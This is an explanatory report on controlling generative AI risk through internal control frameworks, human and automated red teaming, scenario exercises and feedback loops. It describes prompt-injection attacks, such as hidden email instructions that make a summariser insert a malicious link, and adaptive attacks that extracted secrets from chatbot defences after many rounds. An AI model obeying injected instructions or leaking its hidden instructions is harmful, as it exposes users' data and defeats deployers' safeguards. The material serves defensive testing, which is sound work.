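# How Organisations Control Generative AI Risk: Red Teaming, Scenario Exercises and Feedback Loops

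## Internal control, and why generative AI strains it

Organisations that build or use generative AI systems, which produce text, images, code or actions, rely largely on their own procedures to find and limit failures. These include red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), scenario exercises (in which staff rehearse an emergency they would have to handle) and feedback loops (the routes by which findings change the system, its tests or its rules). All are part of internal control, the procedures an organisation runs to keep its operations, reporting and legal compliance reliable.

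A retailer might put a customer-service assistant on its website, using an outside supplier's language model connected to the retailer's returns policy and order database. The assistant answers most questions correctly, but when a customer asks about returning a sale item that arrived as a gift, which the written policy does not cover, it makes up a rule. The retailer needs to find that kind of failure before a customer acts on it, partly because the failure could cost it money. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for invented chatbot answers that sound like policy. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses the Air Canada chatbot case, *Moffatt*, to discuss who is responsible for a chatbot's misleading statements.

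### What internal control means

The most widely used definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that a board, managers and staff carry out to gain "reasonable assurance" of meeting their objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO says this is less than absolute assurance. For the retailer, an operations objective might be that the assistant settles routine questions without costly mistakes, and a reporting objective might be that managers receive accurate complaint figures. A compliance objective might be to meet the California requirement described in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). From 1 January 2027, businesses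 must try to connect California customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back.

Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control stops a failure from happening. For example, the retailer's software blocks any statement about returns that does not come with a passage from the policy. A detective control finds a failure that has already happened, as when an employee reads a daily sample of conversations. A corrective control repairs the damage or its cause, as when staff contact the customer and fill the gap in the policy. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) lists the three separately. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats correction as part of detection in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, on the grounds that finding a failure helps only if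 somebody acts on it in time.

GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, since trying to recover losses afterwards generally costs more. Where they cannot put a suitable preventive control in place, they should strengthen and speed up detection. GAO expects such cases to be rare, but they seem closer to normal with generative AI because no known filter stops every wrong sentence. Organisations therefore have to rely more on detection and correction than they would in a payroll system.

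A control can also fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose the assistant must pass every refund dispute above $200 to a person. If the trigger looks for the word "refund" and many customers write "money back", the design is at fault, because the control would miss disputes even when it ran as intended. If the trigger catches every dispute but nobody reads the queue at weekends, the operation is at fault. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, has auditors test design and operation separately. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors test design by checking whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. They test operation by checking whether such people actually run it that way.

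The PCAOB also ranks the evidence. Asking staff is the weakest form and never suffices alone, watching them work and inspecting documents are better, and re-performing the control is best. For the retailer, re-performance means sending disputes through the hand-off and checking where they end up. The standard concerns financial reporting, but the distinction applies fairly easily to generative AI. The standard's allowance for deviations is harder to apply. The PCAOB accepts that a control may count as effective even though it sometimes deviates from its design, and it sets no limit on the number of deviations.

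### The five components

COSO divides internal control into five components, and its 2026 guidance gives short generative AI examples for each. *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, dates the release to 23 February and stresses that the guidance helps firms apply the 2013 framework but does not update it or list every risk or control. The examples name no firms and include no measured reductions in harm, so they are useful for little beyond showing what a control looks like.

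The first component, the control environment, is the structure of authority, standards and competence within which every other control works. In COSO's example, a legal department adopts an assistant that extracts key clauses from contracts. The department sponsors the tool, limits it to approved types of document and has every user complete a training checklist before release. When it wants to add a new type of clause, it first runs a side-by-side pilot, and the tool's owner reviews the results. COSO wants each tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and answers for the outcome.

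Risk assessment means working out what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, so someone must first write those objectives down. COSO gives the example of a sales-forecasting model that depends on past sales and economic indicators. The firm considers in advance how a shift in the economy could make the past a poor guide, and decides how it will respond. If forecasts miss actual results by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row, it retrains the model or returns to an earlier version. COSO also says to consider first whether the job needs generative AI at all, because ordinary rule-based software is sometimes more reliable and less risky.

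Control activities are the concrete checks. COSO describes an agent that reconciles accounting records and posts a match by itself only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a sample check afterwards. A model can be confident and wrong, so someone must first validate the threshold by comparing the confidence scores with the actual error rate.

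Information and communication, the fourth component, gets the right facts to the people who need them. In COSO's example, a compliance team circulates a weekly summary of detected breaches of the firm's AI policy, along with the detection model's version, its data sources and any upcoming changes to its logic. Readers need the version to tell whether a rise in detected breaches reflects more breaches or a more sensitive model.

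Monitoring checks whether all five components are in place and working. COSO's example is a model that reviews expense claims. The firm retrains it when its precision (the share of flagged claims that deserved a flag) or recall (the share of bad claims that it flags) falls below a set level in any month. Before the new version goes live, people test it alongside the old one, and the control's owner and the reviewers sign off. Continuous measurement can still miss a slow decline, so COSO adds separate evaluations, which internal audit or others might run. These include simulated adversarial exercises, which is where red teaming enters the framework.

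### Traits that controls must allow for

Little in those five components is specific to AI. Generative AI strains internal control because it has traits that COSO says any control over the technology must account for.

Generative AI outputs are probabilistic, so the same question can produce right and wrong answers at different times, and the wrong ones may sound just as sure. COSO advises treating every output as a claim that needs validation. For financial reporting, it says that a manager who approves an accounting match on the AI's output alone is relying on the AI, and the firm must then keep the prompt, configuration and model version as evidence. A manager who redoes the match, on all items or a sample, is not relying on the AI and may need less evidence. COSO also expects the meaning of "control failure" to change, with tolerance ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities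 replacing a single pass or fail. That would make explicit what the PCAOB leaves to judgement, but it would also let managers set the tolerances to match the system's current performance, unless somebody independent can challenge them.

Generative AI systems change often because their models, prompts and retrieved data all change. GAO tells managers who used substantially different controls at different times in a period to evaluate each one separately. On a strict reading, a retailer whose supplier replaced the model in June has two assistants to test that year, and the January results are little evidence about the second. COSO recommends putting prompts, thresholds and data connections under version history, approval and rollback, and reassessing the risk before a change takes effect. This works well for changes the firm makes itself, but badly for a supplier's update that arrives without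 visible notice.

A clerk who misreads the returns policy misleads only the customers they serve, but an AI assistant can repeat the same mistake in every conversation on the subject until somebody stops it. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI process estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and recorded nothing. The team found the gap in its month-end comparison, but it closed its books late and had to adjust the following month. It then added alerts for changed billing patterns. The month-end comparison worked as a detective control, but a public chatbot checked only monthly could repeat an error for up to a month before anyone caught it.

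Finally, almost anyone can start using generative AI without asking permission, for example by pasting a contract into a public chatbot. COSO calls such use outside formal oversight "shadow AI". Every control described so far works only if the firm knows the system exists. COSO therefore places an inventory near the start of its roadmap, backed by periodic scans or surveys. The inventory also lets a firm sort its systems by risk. Surveys are probably weaker than scans, since people who use a forbidden product have a reason not to report it.

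One trait that COSO lists helps with control. Firms can use generative AI to help govern generative AI, for instance by comparing the outputs of several independent models to find inconsistencies. The checking model is also probabilistic, so it needs its own monitoring.

### Red teaming, exercises and feedback loops

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), drawing on earlier histories, traces the ideas behind red teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religious practice. As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for those who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while the "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security adopted the idea of thinking like an adversary to map a system's vulnerabilities. Writers in that field distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts actively try to find weaknesses.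 They also insist that red teaming is not an audit, because people who think it is one may share less about their weak points.

AI companies then broadened the term "red teaming". Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some targeted specific risks, such as those to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Only half led to published examples of specific failures. The term had come to cover nearly any search for bad output, with or without a defined adversary, and Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They could see only what the firms disclosed, so the private work may have been better than the public record. Either way, the term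 is so vague that a firm tells its board very little by reporting that it red-teamed its assistant, unless it also explains who attacked what, and with what aim.

Scenario exercises assume that a failure has already got past the controls. COSO recommends asking "What if…" questions during risk assessment to find hidden dependencies and unusual cases. It also recommends a playbook that matches common AI failures with agreed corrective actions. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would use such a playbook try it out on an imagined failure. The retailer's staff might suppose that on a Saturday night the assistant has begun promising refunds that the firm does not give. They then have to say who would notice, who may switch the assistant off and whether that person knows how, who would tell the customers, and whether the firm would honour the promises. Answering these questions aloud can expose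 gaps in a written plan that looked complete.

In a feedback loop, a firm uses what it has learned to improve the system. In another of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean files but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. The team added a step that classifies each document and sends doubtful faxes to a person, and it required reviewers to confirm each extraction before anyone based a legal decision on it. Later, the team found through quarterly monitoring that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made results worse, and it restored the previous version within 24 hours. But because the checks were quarterly, the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three months.

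Each practice covers a gap that the others leave. A red team might discover that the retailer's assistant invents return terms in cases the policy does not cover. A scenario exercise based on that finding might then show that only one engineer can restore the old settings, and that this engineer does not work weekends. These findings protect customers only after someone rewrites the policy, gives a second person access and reruns the red team's question as a regression test after every change. Without this feedback loop, next year's red team and exercise will find the same problems.

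### Developers and deployers

How much of this a firm can do depends on whether it develops or deploys the model. A developer, which trains the model, can inspect the training data, retrain the model, test it without its safeguards and decide when to release a new version. A deployer, which uses the model in its own product or work, often can do none of these things. COSO warns that when a firm buys any capability from a vendor, it has limited sight of the training data, updates and the vendor's own controls, even if the model runs on the firm's premises. Limited access also restricts testing. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, most outside testers could only send the model requests through an interface. Some experts received versions without safety guardrails, and methods that use language models to attack themselves usually required full access to the model's parameters,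 the numbers that training adjusts.

GAO holds that managers who hand a process to an outside provider remain responsible for the controls over it, and must understand the provider's controls wherever their own objectives depend on them. They may also have to add controls that the provider assumes its customers will run. For a deployer, this means controlling what surrounds the model: the instructions it receives, the documents it can read, the actions it may take, the filters on its answers and the point at which a person takes over. The deployer can also use the contract to require the supplier to give notice of changes.

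The deployer knows some things that the developer doesn't, because it has the customers, the policies and the live conversations. One work cited by Feffer and colleagues argues that effective red teaming requires knowledge of how people use a system. A developer's tests could show that a model tends to invent rules when its sources don't cover a question, but not that this retailer's policy doesn't cover gifts. When the retailer finds the fault, it can report it to the supplier but cannot retrain the model. Until the supplier acts, the retailer's remedy is to write the missing rule or stop the assistant from answering questions about returns.

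## Red teaming by people

Before the retailer opens its assistant to customers, it can give a few people a week to try to make it fail. The retailer has to decide beforehand what counts as harm, and afterwards it has to fix the problems the testers find.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a written policy. In *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?*, Rathi and Nanaiah (2025), of the technology firm Infosys, write that the policy should set out specific risks, categories of harmful behaviour and measurable thresholds. The retailer's policy might list invented return terms, replies that contain another customer's order details, and dangerous advice about a product. The question bank by Feffer and colleagues (2024) also covers which version of the system the team will test, which safeguards are already in place, and why the team is prioritising this weakness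 over others.

The team then works out who could cause each harm and who would suffer it. A thief might try to extract order details, but an honest shopper could also trigger an invented return rule just by asking about a gift. Those harmed may include people who have never used the assistant, such as someone whose address leaks.

The next step is to set rules for the test. The retailer's rules might require testers to use dummy accounts with made-up orders, stay out of the payment system, and stop at once if they see a real customer's data. The question bank covers the testers' time limits, tools, access to the model and instructions, and whether their resources match those of a real adversary.

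Instructions can affect red-teaming results considerably. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions did not define what counted as harmful, while others set out detailed categories with criteria for each. The researchers then turned five real sets of instructions, all written for human testers, into 45 versions that differed in the harm they named and how precisely they named it. They gave every version to the same AI attacker and had another model judge the results. Over 20,812 usable attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that drew a response judged harmful) was 21.7% with instructions that included worked examples and 14.4% without. Changing the risk area shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing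 the model under attack (1.31).

People may not respond to instructions the way an AI attacker does. The examples also came with particular templates, and other features of those templates could explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason to write instructions carefully and keep them with the findings. If the retailer's testers find no privacy failures, that could be because their instructions covered only refunds.

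During the test, the team tests everything the customer will encounter: the model, the returns policy, the order database, the filters and the hand-off to staff. A tester might first ask about a sale item, then about a gift, then about a sale item that arrived as a gift. Another might insist that a shop employee had already promised a refund. Testers should follow up on odd answers, since a slightly wrong reply often helps them find a more serious error.

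For each failure, the testers save the whole conversation, the model version, the settings and the documents that the assistant retrieved. They then try to reproduce it in fresh conversations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that after a single harmful response, a team does not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened, or which other prompts would produce it. If the assistant repeats the invented gift rule in 6 of 20 fresh conversations, the fault is common. Even if it never does, the saved record is evidence that the failure happened once.

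Severity depends on how bad the outcome would be and how easily it occurs. One leaked home address in 200 attempts may deserve a higher severity grade than a rude reply in every tenth conversation. Having two people grade separately helps, because when they disagree, the policy is often unclear.

Finally, each finding goes to a named owner with a date for the repair. The question bank covers who is in charge of the fix, how the firm will judge whether it works, and what holds the owner to account. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. For *Organization Matters*, however, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and found that in several organisations the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. Merging the jobs avoids a hand-off and keeps knowledge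 in one place, but it may give testers a reason to overlook problems they would have to fix themselves.

### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to or work with Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. It describes its findings using a scheme with five main parts.

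The *system* is the complete model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the team imitates, who may be hostile or an ordinary user. *Tactics* are the broad stages of an attack, and *techniques* are the methods used at each stage. The team also writes down the procedure, the steps needed to reproduce the result. The *weakness* is whatever makes the failure possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. Where it can, the team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional attacks on computer systems and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI.

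The paper's worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads these instructions along with the rest of the message and may treat them as commands, which is known as prompt injection. The summary then includes a malicious link, and if the user clicks on it, the scammer may be able to steal data or install harmful software. The attack requires no access to the assistant and no unusual behaviour by the user.

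The same scheme also fits the retailer's gift problem, where nobody is attacking anything:

| Part | Email assistant | Retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, mailbox and summaries | Model, returns policy and order database |
| Actor | Scammer | Honest shopper |
| Tactics and techniques | Concealed instructions in an email | An ordinary question about a gift |
| Weakness | Model confuses material it reads with instructions | Model fills a gap in the policy |
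| Impact | Stolen data or harmful software | Customer relies on terms that don't exist |

Separating weakness from impact helps a firm fix the problem because it can work on either. To address the weakness in the email assistant, the firm could screen incoming messages or use a model trained to prioritise the user's instructions over text in a document. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the risk without removing it. They advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in that input. A cautious firm would therefore also limit the impact, for instance by removing links from summaries.

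### What the team learned from 100 products

Microsoft's red team plans an operation by first identifying a harm that could occur, then asking how somebody might cause it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks, because a team that starts with a favourite attack may demonstrate something unimportant. The harm depends partly on how the model is used, since the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. It also depends on what the model can do, so it is not worth testing a small model with attacks that use encoded text it cannot read.

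The team also recommends testing systems as well as models. In one operation, it examined a video-processing application and found that an outdated software component could let an attacker reach internal resources. The fault was not in the generative model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. Testing only the model can also overstate risk, because other parts of a product may stop a weakness in the model from causing a failure.

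Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many research methods calculate an attack from the model's internal parameters, which takes a lot of computing and requires access that most commercial systems don't give. Hand-written prompts require neither, so staff at a deployer such as the retailer can do much of the useful testing through the same chat window that customers use.

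Testing should also include ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most research on AI safety assumes a hostile user, though harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who did not seek it. A retailer that hires only security specialists as testers could learn a lot about order theft but little about gift returns.

The paper also warns against treating red teaming as benchmarking. To compare models, a firm can use a benchmark, which gives each of them the same fixed set of test items. It can measure only the harms its makers already had in mind. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but people can look for harms that nobody has defined yet. For example, when newer models seemed more persuasive, Microsoft's team connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice. Such findings can later become benchmark items. People can just as easily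 make the opposite mistake and read a red team's count of failures as a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes much red teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a behaviour can occur but does not try to count how often.

These lessons are all a team's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with five case studies but do not report how many failures the 80 operations found or how many turned up later in use. The lessons are sensible, and the case studies show that people can find serious faults by red teaming, but not how many faults remained.

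### Where human judgement comes in

Two of the case studies involve no attacker. In one, Microsoft's testers talked to chatbots while playing a person in distress who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or expressed an intention to harm themselves. A filter for forbidden words would be of little use here, because a reply can be polite and accurate and still be wrong for a person in that state. It may also go wrong only after several turns, so the tester has to imagine what such a person would say next and how the answer would sound to them. The team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The drafts gave testers scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms sorted by severity.

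In the other case, the team looked for gender bias in a text-to-image system. The testers wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The repetition was essential because a single picture of a male boss does not show bias. If the system were equally likely to draw a man or a woman, about 97% of batches of 50 would contain between 18 and 32 men, so a batch with 45 would be strong evidence of a bias towards men. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four sample images from one experiment but do not report the counts.

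Even with a clear tally, people could disagree about what counts as a problem. One person might want an even split, another might want the images to reflect the actual workforce, and a third might object only when a user asks for variety and doesn't get it. The organisation should choose a standard in its policy, preferably before anyone sees the images.

Testers sometimes lack the knowledge to judge an output. Microsoft's team found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team brought in subject experts for several operations. Models have improved greatly since that paper appeared in January 2025 and might now grade such outputs better, but a firm would need experts to grade a sample to find out. The retailer's expert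 might be the person who has run the returns desk for ten years.

Language raises a similar problem. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But all four are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say languages with less training data need further study. They also want people from different cultures to help define harm. Translating English prompts cannot replace that help. A firm that serves customers in Tagalog, for example, should have fluent speakers write the tests and read the answers.

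Firms seem more likely to leave out affected users than any other group. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely drew on user research. When asked whom the work was meant to protect, interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one shopping platform. One contractor recruited users, but chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. Testers who only imagine a user's point of view will tend to find the problems they would have had themselves.

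Involving those users can harm them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A tester interviewed by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, wanted everybody represented on a team, not just white men, but added that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have lasting effects. It is sensible to recruit testers according to the harm being tested. To test for invented return terms, the retailer needs a few customers who have struggled with a return. It should pay them, and it has no reason to ask them to read abuse.

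### What the work does to testers

Testing for the worst harms can hurt the people who do it. Unlike content moderators, who review disturbing material made by others, red teamers have to help produce it, often while playing someone with repugnant aims. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there, then brought the language back to the team. Doing the job well could make testers feel worse about themselves. The researchers also found reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger, and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values.

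The study gives a rough sense of scale. It surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Red teamers had a median of 15 hours of exposure a week, while most of the full sample had 30 to 40. Across the survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and average sleep was fair to good. Sleep tended to be worse among people with more hours of exposure a week (a correlation of 0.36) and longer unbroken stretches (0.43). These correlations don't establish that exposure caused the poor sleep, but they make the length of shifts an obvious thing to limit.

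Earlier evidence looked more positive. For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), researchers consulted trust and safety professionals, paid workers for their time so that quotas would not add stress, and suggested that they alternate with less harmful tasks. They also surveyed people who reviewed the results. Participants generally enjoyed the work, and some called it fun. Both findings may be right. Workers who can switch to another task are in a different position from employees who can't refuse an assignment, and those who disliked the task may have stopped answering surveys about it.

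Knowing that the other party is a machine does not seem to protect people enough from stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text. The paper borrows remedies from other jobs that involve distressing material. Actors use deliberate routines to leave a role behind, so a tester might use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of the session. Teams can also discuss how the work felt as well as what they found, rotate assignments, and limit each tester's exposure, as is done with radiation. These ideas rest on analogy and still need to be tested with red teamers.

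Access to a therapist is not enough either. Everyone Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Gillespie and colleagues say that stigma, insecure jobs and performance targets deter people from seeking help. They criticise event organisers who concluded that nobody had been harmed because nobody had visited the on-call therapists. Prepared prompts may offer some relief, as one tester found it reassuring to run attacks that someone else had written. Automated tools such as Microsoft's open-source PyRIT can also reduce the number of prompts people have to write, but someone usually still reads the output. In the 2026 study of instructions, AI carried out all the attacks, and the researchers had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

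### The "security theater" dispute

Feffer and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the public record showed red teaming changed anything. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies proposed or made various fixes but often gave few details, so outsiders could seldom tell whether a given risk had been removed. Testing time also varied. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release.

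The accompanying survey of 104 research papers found the same looseness. In some, people wrote prompts by hand. In others, a model generated them, or researchers targeted a specific part of a model or its training. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, compared with 19 on harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have given the disputed harms too much attention. The count only partly supports this view, because disputed harms may be the ones users encounter most often.

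The researchers objected to treating red teaming as a cure-all, but they wanted firms to keep using it alongside other evaluations. In each of the six cases, testers had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and offer their scheme and case studies partly in reply. They aim to make attacks not worth carrying out, through repeated rounds of testing and repair like those Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, and do not claim that testing can prove a system safe. This answers the charge of overselling well, but their reply is weaker on follow-up because only one of the five case studies, the video application, describes what the product team changed.

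Interviews with practitioners suggest that public relations is not the only concern about red teaming. Ren and colleagues heard that testing often took place just before release, when the design is hard to change. At one large social media platform, four team members each monitored an assigned list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. Another tester described managers ordering a halt to successful attacks. The study is small, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, so it can't show how common such practices are. Outsiders have few ways to find out, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews with practitioners, notes that industry red teaming often happens in proprietary or confidential settings.

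Newer guidance tries to define the method more precisely. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit group that works on software security, combines traditional adversarial testing with methods specific to AI. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, which is to cover definitions, planning, attack methods, documentation, reporting, and how to fit the tests into a system's life cycle. A related ISO/IEC draft covers how to assess the quality of generative systems that take and produce text, including by red teaming. Shared terms would help buyers who currently can't tell from two suppliers' reports whether they did the same thing.

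Feffer and colleagues (2026) recommend that firms disclose the instructions along with the results, or at least describe the instructions when their exact wording would help attackers. The 2024 question bank calls for reports to include the resources used, the success criteria, the planned repairs and a justification for anything withheld. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns readers of such reports not to reward the companies that report the fewest failures. A retailer that chose its supplier on that basis would favour the one that had searched least thoroughly for failures.

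## Automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, software writes the attacks and usually judges the results, so it can make far more attempts than people can. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a program that attacked an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) about 305,000 times in 23 hours on five graphics processors. People still decide what counts as a failure, and the software will repeat any mistake in that decision across all its attempts.

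### How the loop works

The loop starts with a goal and a set of limits. The retailer's goal might be to make its assistant reveal another customer's order. The limits might allow the attacker only to write a product review, since an outsider can post one but can't edit the returns policy. An attacking model uses the goal and limits to generate a review. The software puts the review where the assistant will find it, sends the assistant an ordinary question about the product and records what it does. A scorer judges whether the attack reached its goal. The attacking model then receives the verdict, often with the assistant's reply, and generates a new version. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

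The scorer can be a program, a model or a person. To test for leaked orders, the retailer could plant an invented order number and have a program search every reply for it. This check takes little compute and gives the same result each time. Detecting an invented return rule is harder because a person or a model has to compare the reply with the policy.

An attacking model learns to exploit whatever the scorer rewards, including the scorer's mistakes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. The target model had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms, and the attacker won by prompting it to reply in Chinese, which the scorer wrongly recorded as a violation. A firm that counted such wins would include the scorer's errors in its count of the target's failures.

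An attacker also learns little about a near miss from a yes-or-no verdict. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) therefore measured how far each attack moved the agent through the series of actions needed to achieve the attacker's goal, and used that measure to improve later attacks. In a simulated workplace chat, their attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best other automatic method they tested. They also point out that a weak agent may look safe only because it can't finish the harmful task.

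PyRIT, the open-source tool from Microsoft's AI red team, gives human testers the parts of this loop. It includes sets of prompts, converters to translate or re-encode them, attack strategies that can run over several turns, and scorers. The tester chooses the target, the goal and the parts to use, then reads the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues present it as a way to support human judgement and cover more risks. For example, if one of the retailer's testers found the invented gift rule by hand, PyRIT could send the assistant the same question in 200 wordings and flag the replies that mention a rule. The tester would then read only the flagged replies and a sample of the rest.

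### Why a fixed list can overstate safety

The simplest automated test sends a fixed list of attacks to every version of a system. It costs little to run, makes versions easy to compare, and works well as a regression test. But it includes only attacks that have already been written, and a developer who knows the list can train a model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against others.

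Another approach is to make many independent attempts without learning from them, which can defeat even a good defence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adaptive attacker does better by using each reply to improve the next attempt. Wallace and colleagues ran the same attacking model both ways. With the same number of queries to the target, it broke more test cases when it could learn from earlier replies, and the advantage of learning was larger with more queries.

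Damianakis and Psounis compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. In each scenario, the agent encounters planted instructions while doing a task for its user. AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded in 10.4% of 949 scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. Four adaptive attacks with similar computing budgets succeeded in 43% to 84%.

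The gap was much smaller against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model trained to resist such attacks. The standard text succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 6. A low score on a fixed list can therefore be roughly right, but a firm can't know that without trying an adaptive attacker. Even then, a stronger attacker might have done better, because the one Damianakis and Psounis built ran on a mid-sized open model.

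The length of the test matters too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. Their attacker made ten attempts per round, kept the five that came closest and used the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. Across more than 20,000 attempts, the researchers tested nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter.

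After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had leaked all three secrets. Two configurations had leaked nothing, and the others had leaked some of the information. The researchers then kept attacking each defence until an attempt scored 0.9 out of 1, the score for extracting all three secrets, or until round 500.

| Defence | How it works | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Rules and a second model block suspicious messages | 39 |
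| Security instructions | The chatbot's instructions forbid revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters | Markers label the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The chatbot's instructions outrank the user's | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules open and close the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Software blocks replies that repeat the instructions | Held for 500 |
| All six together | | Held for 500 |

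The attacker got almost nothing for a long time, then nearly everything in a single round. A tester who stopped at round 200 would have had good reason to approve the hierarchy and sandwich defences, but both had failed by round 277.

This experiment compares short adaptive runs with long ones, not with a fixed list of attacks. But a fixed list resembles a run that stopped early, because neither can contain attacks that take hundreds of rounds of feedback to develop. Deep and colleagues did not report an equally long run without feedback, so their results don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of making more attempts.

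The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues argue that the filter held because no message can make a text search ignore a match, but their scorer also detected leaks by searching for exact text. If the chatbot had paraphrased a secret or written it in code, the filter would have missed it and the scorer would have recorded no leak, a limit the paper acknowledges. The total number of attempts is also unclear, because the paper reports 15,000 across six runs of 5,000, which should make 30,000. Most of the team is from Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

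Still, a simple filter can help when the text to block is known. The retailer could use one to stop its assistant from repeating a staff discount code, though it would be safer to keep the code out of the instructions, as the researchers advise. No filter could list every return rule that the assistant might invent.

The other defences had some effect. With all of them in place but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, and the worst leak scored only 0.1.

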